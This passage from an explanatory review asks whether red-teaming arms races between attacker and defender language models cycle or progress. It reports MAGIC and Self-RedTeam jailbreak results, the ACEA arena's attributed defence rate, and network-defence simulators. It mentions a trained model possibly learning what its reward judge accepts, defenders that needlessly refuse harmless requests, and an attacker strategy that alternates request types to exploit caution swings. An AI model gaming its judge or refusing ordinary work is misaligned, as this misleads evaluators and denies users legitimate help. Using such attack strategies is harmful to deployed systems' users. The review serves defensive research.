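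MAGIC outperformed Self-RedTeam in their tests. On another set of disguised requests, attacks on a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 2.3% of the time after MAGIC's training, compared with 25.5% after Self-RedTeam's and 36.5% before any such training. But the judge that scored these attacks had also supplied the rewards during MAGIC's training, so MAGIC may have learned what that judge accepts. The lead was smaller with a different judge and an outside attack method, when attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time after MAGIC's training, 31.9% after Self-RedTeam's and 44.4% on the original model.

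The defenders also remained easy to beat in longer conversations. When an outside attacker could try ten strategies per harmful request, at least one worked for 85.4% of requests against MAGIC, compared with 94.9% against the original model.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needed to keep learning at all. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Defender's training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | Ordinary harmless requests answered |
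|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker that never changes | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker that keeps learning | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The defender that trained with a learning attacker stopped fewer of these attacks than the other two trained defenders, but it had the advantage of rarely refusing harmless requests. On this evidence, training both sides together gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

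### Crediting the defence for what it stopped

A defence can also get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents an arena that can pair any attacker with any defence around a shared target model. The defence can block or rewrite a request before it reaches the target, or change the target's answer afterwards. The target holds secrets invented for the test, so the judge can tell a real leak from one the target made up.

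The usual, or raw, defence rate counts every round in which the attacker obtains nothing. Shen and colleagues also report an attributed rate, which counts only the rounds in which the defence itself blocked the request or changed the answer. In one 30-round run, a deliberately minimal defence had a raw rate of 1.000 but an attributed rate of 0.000, because the target refused all 30 requests unaided. A second run with a different target gave the same result. Another developer's defence blocked all six attacks it faced and scored 1.000 on both measures.

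A forecaster who saw only the raw rate would have expected the minimal defence to protect other models too, but it would have failed with a target that answered the requests. The raw rate could also hide a cycle, because if the target refuses everything, every defence scores 1.000 against every attacker.

When a defence blocks a request, the arena still runs it on the target and scores the answer without delivering it. Two attackers that lose every round can therefore score differently, depending on how much harm they would have done. This addresses the problem Cartlidge called disengagement. ACEA can also feed advice from each round into the next without retraining either side, so researchers could use it to study arms races between models whose weights they can't change.

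### How security differs from Go

In Go, both players follow the same rules and any program can play any other. In security, attackers and defenders have different roles, but so did the predator and prey robots, and their strategies still cycled. This asymmetry matters less than which side has to commit first and what the defender can see before it acts.

A language model reads a request before answering it, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player must commit to a move before seeing the opponent's. In principle, the model can find the best response to each request separately, because improving one response doesn't require worsening another. Seeing the attack first therefore favours lasting progress, provided that the defender can recognise it.

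In practice, the same network produces every answer, so learning to refuse one kind of request can change its response to others. The defender that trained against an unchanging attacker became safer but refused more ordinary, harmless requests. If an attacker is rewarded for both harmful answers and needless refusals, it can send harmless requests that look suspicious when the defender is cautious, then switch to harmful requests that look innocent when the defender becomes lenient. A defender that can't tell these requests apart may alternate between caution and leniency.

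Network defenders have an even harder time because they often can't see the attack. In the MAL Simulator, adding a 1% rate of false and missed alerts raised the hand-written rule's average loss from about 6,100 points to 61,700. Defenders also have limited time. In CAGE 4, restoring a machine occupies an agent for five steps. Hidden information and limited resources therefore favour cycling, because a defender that can't watch or protect everything may need to vary what it protects, much as a poker player varies bets.

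Persistent patches make cycles less likely. If each new defender stops every attack the previous one stopped, plus at least one more, old attacks never become useful again and the defenders can't return to an earlier strategy. Ordinary software patches can come close to this, as can repairs carried over between rounds in CyberArena. Retraining a neural network doesn't guarantee it, because the network can lose earlier defenses as it learns new ones.

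A patch can also slow a service down or block legitimate users. Its owner may then remove it once the attack seems to have gone, and the attack can come back. Resistance also had drawbacks for the bacteria that evolved alongside a virus and for the KataGo programs trained in an arms race. Patches therefore favour lasting progress only if their drawbacks are small.

Security also has no fixed list of strategies. Software changes can introduce new flaws, and attackers can combine old methods in new ways. Wen and colleagues found that their attacker produced combinations that weren't in its first examples. New attacks don't cause cycles by themselves, and may make them rarer, because an attacker with a new method has less reason to return to an old one. But because new attacks keep appearing, a defender can keep improving against past ones without becoming much harder to beat.

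### What would settle the question

Researchers could save attackers and defenders throughout several separate training runs and test every attacker against every defender. Saving ten of each from each of five runs would give 2,500 pairings. For language models, 320 requests per pairing would give a margin of error of at most about 5.5 percentage points. CAGE 4 would need many more episodes and several random seeds for each defender. As with self-play systems, researchers should publish the full table of results as numbers.

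They would also need to train new attackers from scratch against a series of frozen defenders. The combined results would distinguish three outcomes:

- If old attackers regain their success against later defenders, the defenders are forgetting and training may be cycling.
- If old attackers keep failing but new ones succeed with little training, the defenders have learned to stop only the attacks they have met.
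- If old attackers keep failing and new ones need ever more training to succeed, the defenders are making lasting progress.

The tests should include harmless requests or ordinary network users, because a defender that blocks everything would look like the third case. Tests of language models should also measure the attributed defence rate. Repeating the comparison with defenders that also train against stored attackers would show how much the results depend on the training method.
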